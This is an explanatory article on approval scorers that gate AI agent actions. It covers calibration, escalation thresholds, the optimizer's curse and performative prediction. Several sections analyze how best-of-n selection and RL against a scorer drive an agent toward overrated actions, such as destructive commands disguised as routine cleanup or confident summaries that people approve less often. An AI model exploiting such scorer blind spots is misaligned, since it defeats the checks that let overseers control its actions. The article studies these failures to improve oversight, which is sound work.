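# Why approval scores become miscalibrated when an agent is optimized to maximize them

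## What is an approval scorer, and when are its probabilities calibrated?

An approval scorer is a model that estimates how likely a person is to approve an action that an AI agent proposes. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending an email, editing a file, or issuing a refund. People cannot check every action, so developers train a scorer on people's past approval decisions and use its output, a number between 0 and 1, in place of some of the checking.

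An approval score works as a probability only if it matches how often people approve actions with that score. For example, people should approve about nine in ten of the actions that score 0.9. Statisticians call this calibration, and developers usually test it on past decisions of the same kind as those in the training data. A scorer can pass that test and still give scores that are too high once developers select or train the agent to score well.

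### From a log of decisions to a score

An approval scorer is trained on a log of users' decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which low-risk actions run immediately, medium-risk actions run after a notice and a short window for cancelling, and the remaining actions wait until the user approves, rejects or modifies them. Each time an action waits for the user, the log records the request, the proposed action and the decision. An approval is labeled 1 and a rejection is labeled 0.

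Corrections are harder to code. The simplest method is to code a correction as a rejection of the original proposal and an approval of the edited version, but this is too harsh if the person only changed a greeting. The customer-support system in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) logs each machine-written note before and after a support worker edits it. Because some edits reflect personal taste, its developers train only on pairs with a clear gain in quality. Edits can also serve as preferences between two texts, as examples to imitate or as a reward, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) finds that no single method is always best. Both works deal with text, but the coding problem is the same for actions. Because a person wrote part of the edited version, it is not a sample of what the agent does. A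 scorer can learn from edited versions, but a calibration check should count only the agent's own proposals.

The labels also record clicks, which don't always reflect a judgment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of these users approve by reflex. A scorer trained on their clicks could be perfectly calibrated at predicting clicks and still predict poorly what users would want if they read the command.

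Developers then fit a classifier, a model that takes the request and the proposed action as input and returns a score s. They adjust its parameters to minimize the log loss, or cross-entropy, over the n logged decisions:

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ) )

Here yᵢ is 1 if the person approved action i and 0 otherwise. Confident mistakes raise the loss most. A score of 0.99 for a rejected action adds 4.6 to the sum, while a score of 0.5 adds 0.7. The expected loss is lowest when s equals the true approval probability for every input, so minimizing it pushes the scorer toward calibration. Real networks fall short of that ideal. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large image classifiers of the time were far more confident than accurate, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples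 correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. A common fix is Platt scaling. The developer fits two numbers a and b on held-out labels and reports σ(az + b), where z is the network's raw output and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This takes few labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report that about a hundred were enough for a model that scores answers to mathematics problems.

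An early example with real usage data is GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used two weeks of logs from 535 programmers, containing about 168,000 suggestions, to train a classifier on features such as the suggestion's length, the programmer's last five actions and a numerical summary of the surrounding code. The programmers accepted 21.4% of suggestions, but a "reject" in this log often means only that the programmer kept typing. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers labeled afterwards what they had been doing at each moment, and adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. Approval therefore depends on the person's state as well as on the action, and logs seldom record that state.

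Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to approving agent actions in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked people whether an assistant should share particular data with particular tools, and predicted the answers with a language model that saw the user's earlier decisions and those of similar users. The model predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions from 181 people correctly; a constant prediction of "allow" would have been correct for 69% of them. Predictions with a reported confidence of at least 0.91 were correct 94.4% of the time, but covered only 26% of requests. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the data set kept only answers of "always share" or "never share", so decisions in a live log would probably be harder to predict.

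Developers use a finished score in two ways. They can use it as a gate, letting actions above a cutoff run without review and sending the rest to a person. They can also use it as a target, selecting or training the agent to produce actions with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses for one model at Meta, though for chat replies rather than actions. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji. They proposed using it to check new versions of the chatbot before release, and they also trained the chatbot on its scores.

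That classifier also shows how a useful score can be a bad probability. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, and the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data to give the model enough examples to learn from. If the classifier is calibrated on that enriched data, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real rate of roughly 0.9%. Average scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with actual heart rates across ten versions of the chatbot. That is enough for ranking versions, but not for a rule that treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a heart.

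### A small example

In a hypothetical example, an agent receives equal numbers of routine and unusual requests, and the scorer gives each of its proposals either 0.9 or 0.3. On routine requests, 80% of the agent's proposals score 0.9, and people approve 95% of those. On unusual requests, only 10% score 0.9, and people approve 50% of those. For both kinds of request, people approve 30% of the proposals that score 0.3.

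| Request | Score | Share of all proposals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 40% | 95% |
| Unusual | 0.9 | 5% | 50% |
| Routine | 0.3 | 10% | 30% |
| Unusual | 0.3 | 45% | 30% |

Across both kinds of request, people approve (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.81/0.90 = 90% of the proposals that score 0.9 (the factor of one half for each kind cancels). They approve 30% of those that score 0.3. The scorer is therefore calibrated, even though a score of 0.9 is 5 points too low for routine proposals and 40 points too high for unusual ones. These errors cancel because the agent produces eight times as many routine proposals as unusual ones at that score.

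### Measuring calibration

Perfect calibration means that, for every score p,

P(approved | score = p) = p

The probability is taken over requests and the actions the agent proposes for them, so it depends on both the scorer and the agent. This is easy to forget when a developer quotes it as a property of the scorer alone.

A reliability diagram shows whether scores are calibrated. The analyst sorts actions into bins by score and plots the approval rate in each bin against the average score. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate scores that are too high. The example has two points, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9), both on the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many actions are in each bin or what kinds they are.

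Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × | approval rate in bin m − average score in bin m |

where nₘ is the number of actions in bin m. For the example the sum is 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 0 = 0. If the analyst computes the gaps separately for routine and unusual requests, the result is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.04, which the pooled figure hides.

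The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. It rewards calibration together with the ability to tell good actions from bad, and one can separate the two by algebra that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full. Suppose a share w of actions receives score p, and people approve a fraction q of them. Their expected squared error is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Summing over all scores, with ȳ for the overall approval rate, gives

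Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Forecasters call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated scorer. Resolution measures how much approval rates differ between scores, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the overall share of actions that people approve. In the example, the base rate is 57% and the Brier score is 0 − 0.089 + 0.245 = 0.156.

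A scorer that gives every proposal 0.57 is also perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because people approve 57% of the proposals. But it is useless, since it can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. ECE doesn't reflect this flaw, but the Brier score does, because resolution drops to zero and the score rises to 0.245. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this base-rate forecast as the benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but choose between methods using the Brier score and log loss.

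This matters in practice because base rates for approvals can be extreme. A constant score of 0.97 would look calibrated on Claude Code's permission prompts. On the plans that the same agent presents for approval, the constant would have to be 0.61, because users reject 39% of them. In the Copilot study, Mozannar and colleagues call their classifier well calibrated because its ECE was 0.10, but a constant score of 0.214 would have had a lower ECE. The better evidence for their model is that it ranked a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one 78% of the time.

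A good result on past decisions is strong evidence about future ones only if both come from the same population. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, bounds the risk of a misleading sample: if predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, fewer than one in 200 samples of 500 cases will show an error below 0.05. A few hundred logged decisions are therefore enough to expose a large average error. Guo and colleagues also state that their repair methods assume the training, validation and test data share one distribution, but a change in the agent changes that distribution.

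### When to act without review

Suppose a review costs r and a wrong automatic action, one that a person would have rejected, costs w. A right automatic action costs nothing. If the score s is a true probability, then letting the action run has an expected cost of (1 − s)w, and sending it to a person costs r. Automation is cheaper when (1 − s)w < r, that is, when

s > 1 − r/w

This cutoff is the escalation threshold. With r = 1 and w = 8, it is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If a mistake is as bad as 100 reviews, the threshold rises to 0.99.

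In the example, proposals at 0.9 run automatically and proposals at 0.3 go to a person. The average cost per request is 0.45 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.36 for mistakes plus 0.55 for reviews, or 0.91 in total, against 1 if people review everything. The constant scorer at 0.57 sends everything to review and saves nothing. A constant 0.97 would be worse than reviewing everything, because it always clears the threshold and lets every action through. Even the calibrated scorer runs some proposals that should be reviewed. An unusual proposal at 0.9 has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 = 4 when it runs automatically, four times the cost of a review. A scorer that could tell unusual proposals from ordinary ones would bring the total down to 0.76.

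Calibration justifies computing the cutoff from the costs. Höltgen shows this with the example of a person who uses a rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the forecast is calibrated at each value, the cutoff computed from the costs gives the best total result of any cutoff on that forecast. A different forecast could still give a better result.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that predict a human decision and then either act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. Its first theorem is that, with calibrated probabilities, 1 − r/w is the unique threshold that minimizes expected cost. Its second theorem covers estimates that equal the true probability plus a constant bias μ. A cutoff of τ on the estimate is then a cutoff of τ − μ on the true probability, and expected cost rises with the size of μ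 in either direction. With μ = 0.1 and the threshold of 0.875, actions run automatically from a true probability of 0.775 upward. At 0.775, the expected cost of a mistake is 0.225 × 8 = 1.8, nearly twice the cost of the skipped review. The bias raises expected cost only through actions whose true probability lies between the two cutoffs.

A developer could correct a constant bias by measuring it and moving the threshold, but measurements in the same work suggest that real biases vary. The two researchers tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and content moderation, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The model was overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points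 too low in one loan-approval condition to 27 points too high in one moderation condition. No single shift of the threshold can correct errors in both directions. The example has the same problem on a small scale.

The formula also makes the optimistic assumption that reviews are reliable and have a fixed cost. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers become less reliable as escalations accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many cases the system has already sent them.

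### Selecting and training the agent on the score

An approval threshold can unintentionally become an optimization target. If the agent can retry whenever a proposal falls below the threshold, the proposals that get through are those that happened to score high enough. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyzes such a loop and proves that allowing more attempts can raise the share of automated answers without guaranteeing that those answers are better.

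In best-of-n selection, the agent draws n candidate actions for a request, the scorer rates them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The underlying model does not change. Mozannar and colleagues tried a form of this on Copilot's acceptance model, using every possible opening portion of a correct solution as a candidate. When the prompt already contained some code, the top-scoring candidate for more than 60 of 164 programming problems ended within the first fifth of the solution. In these cases, a fragment outscored the complete solution because programmers readily accept short fragments.

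Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action for a given request. Training raises the probability of actions that earn high scores. To keep the agent from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the standard definition. For a new policy π and the base policy π₀ that the agent had before optimization, it is

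KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

with the sum over all actions a. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The same yardstick applies to best-of-n, for which the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this as an upper bound and gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. Developers can combine the two methods: Han and colleagues picked the best of four replies, trained the chatbot on the winners, and added a KL penalty.

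For each request, training with the penalty aims to maximize

average score under π − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

A large β makes the penalty weak and the optimization pressure strong. (Many papers write β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse of the convention here.) The best possible policy has a simple form:

π_β(a) = π₀(a) exp(βs(a)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, as in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), takes one step. Substituting π_β into the objective turns it into (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies coincide, so the maximum lies exactly at π = π_β. Physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better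 viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) spells out its meaning for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states it for whole sequences of an agent's steps. It is an idealization, because a real training run only approximates this policy.

Under this formula, if one action scores 0.9 and another scores 0.3 for the same request, optimization multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by exp(0.6β), which is about 20 when β = 5. Two actions with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other, even if people would approve one and reject the other. The mix of incoming requests also stays the same, because the agent chooses only its actions. The true approval probability is not in the formula, so it affects the new policy only to the extent that the score reflects it.

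## Why can a calibrated score become too high once the agent maximizes it?

When a system picks the action with the highest score, it tends to pick one whose score is too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it affects any noisy estimate. It only partly explains why a calibrated scorer fails, because calibration already accounts for noise. A scorer that is calibrated separately for every request can stay calibrated under any amount of optimization. Real scorers are calibrated only on average over past requests and actions, so an optimized agent's scores can become too high in several ways.

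### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value plus random noise that averages zero. The highest estimate is still too high on average, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its noise is positive.

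Suppose an agent draws 16 candidate actions, and people would approve each of them with probability 0.70. The scorer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Since the actions are equally good, the one with the largest noise gets the top score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The top score is therefore too high by 0.05 × 1.77 ≈ 0.09 on average, so the system reports about 0.79 for an action that people approve 70% of the time.

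The error shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then rank first without being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options in a correction to their paper. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the error falls to 0.54, and at three standard deviations it falls to 0.07.

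Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains for general readers, is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule and to choose by the resulting posterior mean. If true approval probabilities vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the posterior mean in the normal model is

m + λ × (raw score − m), with λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

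The posterior mean pulls every raw score toward the prior mean, and pulls more strongly when the noise is large. With m = 0.50, τ = 0.10 and σ = 0.05, λ is 0.8. The highest of 16 raw scores averages 0.70, but the action behind it has an average approval probability of 0.66. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives this gap as σ√(1 − λ) times the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws, which here comes to 0.04. The posterior mean for the same action averages 0.66, matching its average approval probability. Because every score shrinks by the same factor, the reported number changes but the same action still scores highest.

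A scorer is unbiased if, among actions with the same true probability, the scores average to that probability. It is calibrated if, among actions with the same score, the true probabilities average to that score. The raw score is unbiased but not calibrated. Shrinking it to the posterior mean makes it calibrated but introduces bias, so an action with a true probability of 0.80 gets 0.74 on average. Calibration is the property that matters when a system selects an action, because the system has the score but not the true probability. An approval scorer that is well trained on log loss already does this shrinking.

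The textbook curse therefore applies mainly to raw measurements, such as an average over a few test items. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, reused test set. With 16 test items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with 16 items, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking it by an estimated λ brought it within 0.6 points of the true value.

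### Why selection by score can leave calibration intact

Consider a single request, with π₀ again the base policy and s(a) the score of action a, and let q(a) be the action's true approval probability. Suppose optimization changes the probability of each action by a factor that depends only on its score:

π(a) = π₀(a) × g(s(a))

Among actions with score p, the approval rate under the new policy is then

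Σ π₀(a) g(p) q(a) / Σ π₀(a) g(p) = Σ π₀(a) q(a) / Σ π₀(a)

where each sum runs over the actions with s(a) = p. The factor g(p) is the same for all of them, so it cancels. The right-hand side is the approval rate at score p under the base policy. Optimization changes how often each score occurs, but not how often people approve actions with that score.

Both forms of optimization fit this description. For the idealized result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, g(s) is exp(βs)/Z. For best-of-n selection, let F(p) be the probability that one base action scores p or less, and F(p⁻) the probability that it scores less than p. Then

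g(p) = [F(p)ⁿ − F(p⁻)ⁿ] / [F(p) − F(p⁻)]

The numerator is the probability that the winning score is exactly p, and the denominator is the probability that a single draw scores p. Since the n candidates are independent draws and the system breaks ties at random, a winner with score p is on average no better or worse than the other actions the base policy produces at that score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a continuous version of this result. They rank the possible answers to a prompt by score and write Q(u) for the average true reward at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The average true reward of the best of n is then

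V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The curve Q does not depend on n, and a larger n only moves weight toward the curve's upper end. The formula also implies that best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Platt scaling can therefore correct the number the system reports for an action, but it cannot change which action is selected.

As β increases in the exponential formula, the average score for the request rises at a rate equal to the variance of s under the current policy. The average approval probability changes at a rate equal to the covariance of s and q. If the scorer is calibrated for this request, the two rates are equal. If the covariance is smaller than the variance, the average score rises faster than the average approval probability. If the covariance is negative, the average approval probability falls while the average score continues to rise.

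So a scorer that is calibrated at every score level for every request remains calibrated after either kind of optimization. This is less demanding than it may seem, because the scorer need not know the true probability of each action. It only has to be right on average over the actions that share a score within one request. But developers can hardly ever check this condition, since a log usually contains only one or a few decisions for any particular request. They check a pooled average instead, and the pooled average can be right while the scores of an optimized agent go wrong in four ways:

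1. Calibration holds only on average over requests, and selection changes the mix of requests at each score.
2. Some overrated actions are too rare in the log to affect the measured error.
3. Training produces new actions, or changes the mix of actions that share a score.
4. People's approval decisions change.

### Calibration that holds only on average over requests

In the example of routine and unusual requests, 95% of routine proposals and 50% of unusual ones are approved at score 0.9. These rates average to 90% only because routine proposals are eight times as common at that score, and best-of-n changes this ratio.

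With n = 16, the system finds a proposal that scores 0.9 unless all 16 candidates score 0.3. The probability of finding one is 1 − 0.2¹⁶, or almost exactly 1, for a routine request. For an unusual request it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.815. The approval rate among selected proposals that score 0.9 is therefore

(1 × 0.95 + 0.815 × 0.50) / (1 + 0.815) = 1.357 / 1.815 ≈ 75%

| Candidates per request | Routine requests with a winner at 0.9 | Unusual requests with a winner at 0.9 | Approval rate at 0.9 |
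|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 34% | 83% |
| 16 | 100% | 81% | 75% |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |

As the proof requires, the approval rate at a score of 0.9 does not change within either kind of request. But the share of proposals at that score that come from unusual requests rises from one in nine to nearly half with n = 16. The exponential formula with β = 5 has almost the same effect, giving an overall approval rate of 76% at 0.9.

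Selection still helps in this example. People approve 71% of the selected proposals, up from 57% before selection. But the average score rises from 0.57 to 0.84, an increase about twice as large as the real improvement.

We should generally expect high scores to be less reliable on requests where they are rare, because fewer of the actions for those requests are good. For example, a scorer might give 0.9 to 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, whatever the request. If 80% of the actions for a request are good, then 97% of those scoring 0.9 are good. If only 10% of the actions are good, then 50% of those scoring 0.9 are good. Similarly, a larger share of a medical test's positive results are false when the disease is rare. If high scores were instead most reliable where they are rare, selection would make the scores too low.

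*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su et al., 2026) measured the effect in models that estimate the probability that an answer to a problem is correct. These models judge correctness rather than approve agent actions, but the selection step is the same. Of the individual answers that the paper's 9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% were correct. When the system kept the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each problem, only 78% of the winners in that score range were correct. The paper also tested 113 pairs of models, in which one wrote answers and the other scored them. When the winner was chosen from 16 answers, the winners' scores were too high for 111 of the pairs, even after conventional calibration on individual answers.

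They also prove that accuracy at a fixed score cannot rise as n grows if answers to easier problems tend to score higher and, at any given score, are correct at least as often as answers to harder problems. This is because an answer with score s wins only if the other n − 1 candidates score lower, which is less likely on an easy problem, where many candidates score highly, than on a hard one. As n grows, a larger share of the winners at score s therefore comes from hard problems.

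The data fit this explanation. Zhuang and colleagues roughly estimated how easy each problem was from the average score of the competing answers. Among answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 98.3% were correct on the easiest third of this scale, 93.4% in the middle and 75.6% on the hardest. The competing scores therefore contain information about the winner that its own score lacks. In principle, the remedy is a score that is calibrated given all the information that decides whether the system returns an answer. Another theorem in the same work shows that selection cannot upset the calibration of such a score.

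### Overrated actions that are rare in the log

A scorer can also be badly wrong about a few actions while its measured calibration is excellent. Suppose for some request, 99% of the base policy's actions score 0.45, and people approve 45% of them. The other 1% score 0.95, and people approve none of them. The 1% might be commands that look like a routine cleanup but would delete the wrong folder.

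The rare actions add only 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 to the expected calibration error. A sample of 500 decisions would contain about five of them. If good actions on other requests also score 0.95, the few rejections might not stand out in the bin for that score.

Let γ be the excess score of the bad actions, which here is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. The exponential formula multiplies their odds by exp(βγ). With β = 10, βγ is 5 and the multiplier is about 148, so their share of the optimized agent's actions is

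0.01 × 148 / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 60%

The average score rises from 0.455 to 0.75, while the approval rate falls from 45% to 18%. The example resembles a simplified model in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which is about choosing which outputs to relabel.

The rarity of bad actions gives little protection. If a fraction ε of base actions is bad, bad actions make up half of the optimized agent's actions once βγ reaches ln((1 − ε)/ε). This threshold is 4.6 if one base action in a hundred is bad, 9.2 for one in ten thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. Making bad actions ten times rarer raises the threshold by only about 2.3, but developers then need about ten times as many logged decisions to find the same number of examples.

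Best-of-n finds rare actions more slowly, because a bad action has to appear among the candidates before it can win. If 1% of actions are bad, the probability that at least one appears is 15% for n = 16 and 47% for n = 64, and it takes about 91 candidates to reach 60%. Gui and colleagues prove a more general bound: if two scorers differ only in how good their top-ranked fraction δ of answers is, the average true reward of best-of-n differs between them by at most nδ times the range of possible rewards. A defect in the top 1% therefore has little effect until n approaches 100, so a test with a small n can look reassuring even when the scorer has such a defect.

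It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Gui and colleagues examined public collections with 32 answers per prompt, covering several subjects and reward models, and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation, which is evidence against assuming that every scorer has such a defect. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to learn much about errors that affect one answer in a thousand, and training with a large β can make such answers common. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately creates the problem by corrupting the highest scores of a reward model for summaries, and also finds that a larger n makes best-of-n more likely to pick a summary whose score is too high.

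### New actions, and new mixtures of old ones

The proof assumes that optimization reweights actions by their scores and does nothing else. Best-of-n does exactly this, since every candidate comes from the base policy. Reinforcement learning only approximates it. Each training step adjusts parameters that affect many actions, so raising the probability of one action also changes the probability of similar actions. Over many steps, the agent can start to take actions that the base policy would almost never produce.

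Historical calibration provides no evidence about such actions. The scorer still gives each of them a number, but it extrapolates that number from actions that people did review. Even if these scores are not too high on average, training will tend to make the actions the scorer overrates more common and the ones it underrates less common.

Calibration can also fail without any new actions. Suppose proposals that list every change and proposals that give only a confident summary both score 0.9 for the same request, but people approve all of the first kind and half of the second. If the base policy produces 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the approval rate at that score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. The exponential formula preserves the 80:20 ratio because the scores are equal. But a confident summary might be easier for the network to learn, since the same wording suits many requests.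 If training raises the share of summaries to 60%, the approval rate falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, even though the mix of requests and all the scores stay the same.

A scorer calibrated for each request therefore stays calibrated only under the idealized forms of optimization. To stay calibrated under every change to the agent's policy, it would have to give each action its true approval probability.

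Finally, q(a) itself can change. In the other three cases, people would judge an action just as they did before. But if the agent's behavior changes how carefully people review actions or what they are willing to accept, even a score that was correct for every action can become wrong.

### Spurious gains in published research

Developers who report an optimized agent's average score as its expected approval rate are using a method common in operations research. Researchers there fit a model to past decisions, use it to find better ones, and then use a model again to predict the improvement. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation and argue that the usual checks do not make it reliable. The winner's curse is another name for the effect Smith and Winkler described.

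Bastani and colleagues first searched the journal *Management Science* to see how common the method is. They found 875 candidate papers from 2015 to 2024. A language model narrowed these to 111, which the researchers read in full. They identified 55 papers that estimate a model, optimize a decision with it and report an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 evaluated the new decisions with exactly the same model that had produced them. To justify their estimates, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability and 7 its calibration. The sample covers one journal, so it does not establish how common the practice is elsewhere.

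The problem comes down to one equation, given here in the notation for approvals:

average score − real approval rate = Σ π(a)(s(a) − q(a))

The sum weights each action's error by how often the new policy takes that action. With the old policy's weights, the sum would be zero, because historical calibration means that positive and negative errors cancel. Optimization shifts the weights toward actions with high scores, including those whose scores are too high.

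A common safeguard is to train a second model on separate data and use it only for evaluation. This works when the errors are random noise, because the second model will not repeat the first model's chance overestimates. Bastani and colleagues constructed two cases in which this safeguard fails because both models make the same systematic error.

In the first case, the model is too simple. The outcome depends on a single setting t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum at t₀, then drops to 0 at t = 1. The researcher fits a straight line through the origin to past data spread evenly over all settings. If the maximum is 1 and t₀ is 0.99, the fitted line is 0.995t, which is very accurate on those data, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. But the line is highest at t = 1, so the optimizer chooses that setting. The predicted outcome there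 is 0.995, and the real one is 0. More data would not help, and a second model trained on separate data would produce the same line.

A calibration check would barely show the error either. In a reliability diagram with ten equal bins, the top bin would have an average prediction of 0.95 and an average outcome of 0.91. That 4-point gap hides an error of almost 100 points at the one setting the optimizer chooses. The model is miscalibrated at some score levels, but only in 1% of the data, as with the rare commands above.

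In the second case, the model family includes the true model, but training uses regularization, which keeps parameters small to avoid fitting noise. Past decisions sent nearly everyone to location B and very few people to location A. The location makes no difference, and a person's outcome is b times a personal trait x, which averages zero. Because almost everyone went to B, the data barely show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, and regularization splits the coefficient evenly between the two effects. Predictions for B are still right, but for A the model predicts bx/2 instead of bx. People with a negative x therefore seem to do better in A, and the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b from sending them there, when the real gain is zero. Enough data at both locations would remove the error, but models trained on separate samples of this data would predict the same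 false gain.

The researchers then ran a realistic simulation based on proposals to match refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Published studies had predicted that such matching would raise employment by 22% to 75%. In the simulation, employment depended on the person and on the city, but no type of person did especially well in any particular city, so no assignment that filled all the places could raise the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees randomly placed in 43 cities, optimized the placement of 1,000 more, and repeated the evaluation 250 times.

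The models were well calibrated and fairly accurate on test data, yet all of them predicted gains from the optimized placements. Boosted decision trees, which one of the published studies used, predicted a gain of about 60%. Evaluating the placements with models trained on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one type of model, reduced it for the boosted trees, and did not reduce it for a regularized logistic regression. An estimate based only on people whose actual placement matched the proposed one was unbiased but too noisy to settle the question.

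The held-out test accurately measured the average error on placements drawn from the old distribution. With 43 cities, the data included few people of any given type in any given city, so errors for those combinations had little effect on the average. The optimizer compared all the cities for each person and favored the combinations with the highest predictions. Bastani and colleagues consider this most dangerous when there is enough data to train a convincing model but too little to check the decisions the optimizer selects. They stress that their simulation does not prove that refugee matching fails. After they shared their criticism, one of the original research teams produced new estimates from observed outcomes, which did support real gains.

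## What does the theory of performative prediction say about a scorer that changes the actions it judges?

When an optimized agent's scores turn out too high, the developer can collect new decisions on its actions and refit the scorer. If the developer then optimizes the agent against the new scorer, its actions change again. Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies such loops, where using a model changes the data it has to fit. Its results give conditions under which repeated refitting converges, and show that the resulting scorer can still be of little use.

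### The distribution map

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped the usual assumption in supervised learning that data come from one fixed distribution. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution that depends on the model, D(θ). They call D the distribution map. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

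The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, such as log loss or squared error. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to its own data, so refitting it on those data returns the same model:

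θ_PS = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_PS)

Stability and optimality are different goals, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The real probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Refitting by squared error turns θ into μ + εθ, so the stable value, which refitting leaves unchanged, is μ/(1 − ε). The optimal value, which minimizes the squared error once the prediction's influence is counted, is μ/(1 − 2ε).

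With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a developer who ignored the prediction's influence on the coin would predict heads 70% of the time for X = 1, but the coin would then land heads 74% of the time. Refitting moves the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where it matches the coin's actual probability and is stable. The optimal model is miscalibrated, since it predicts 83% when the actual probability is 77%, but its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Its squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model.

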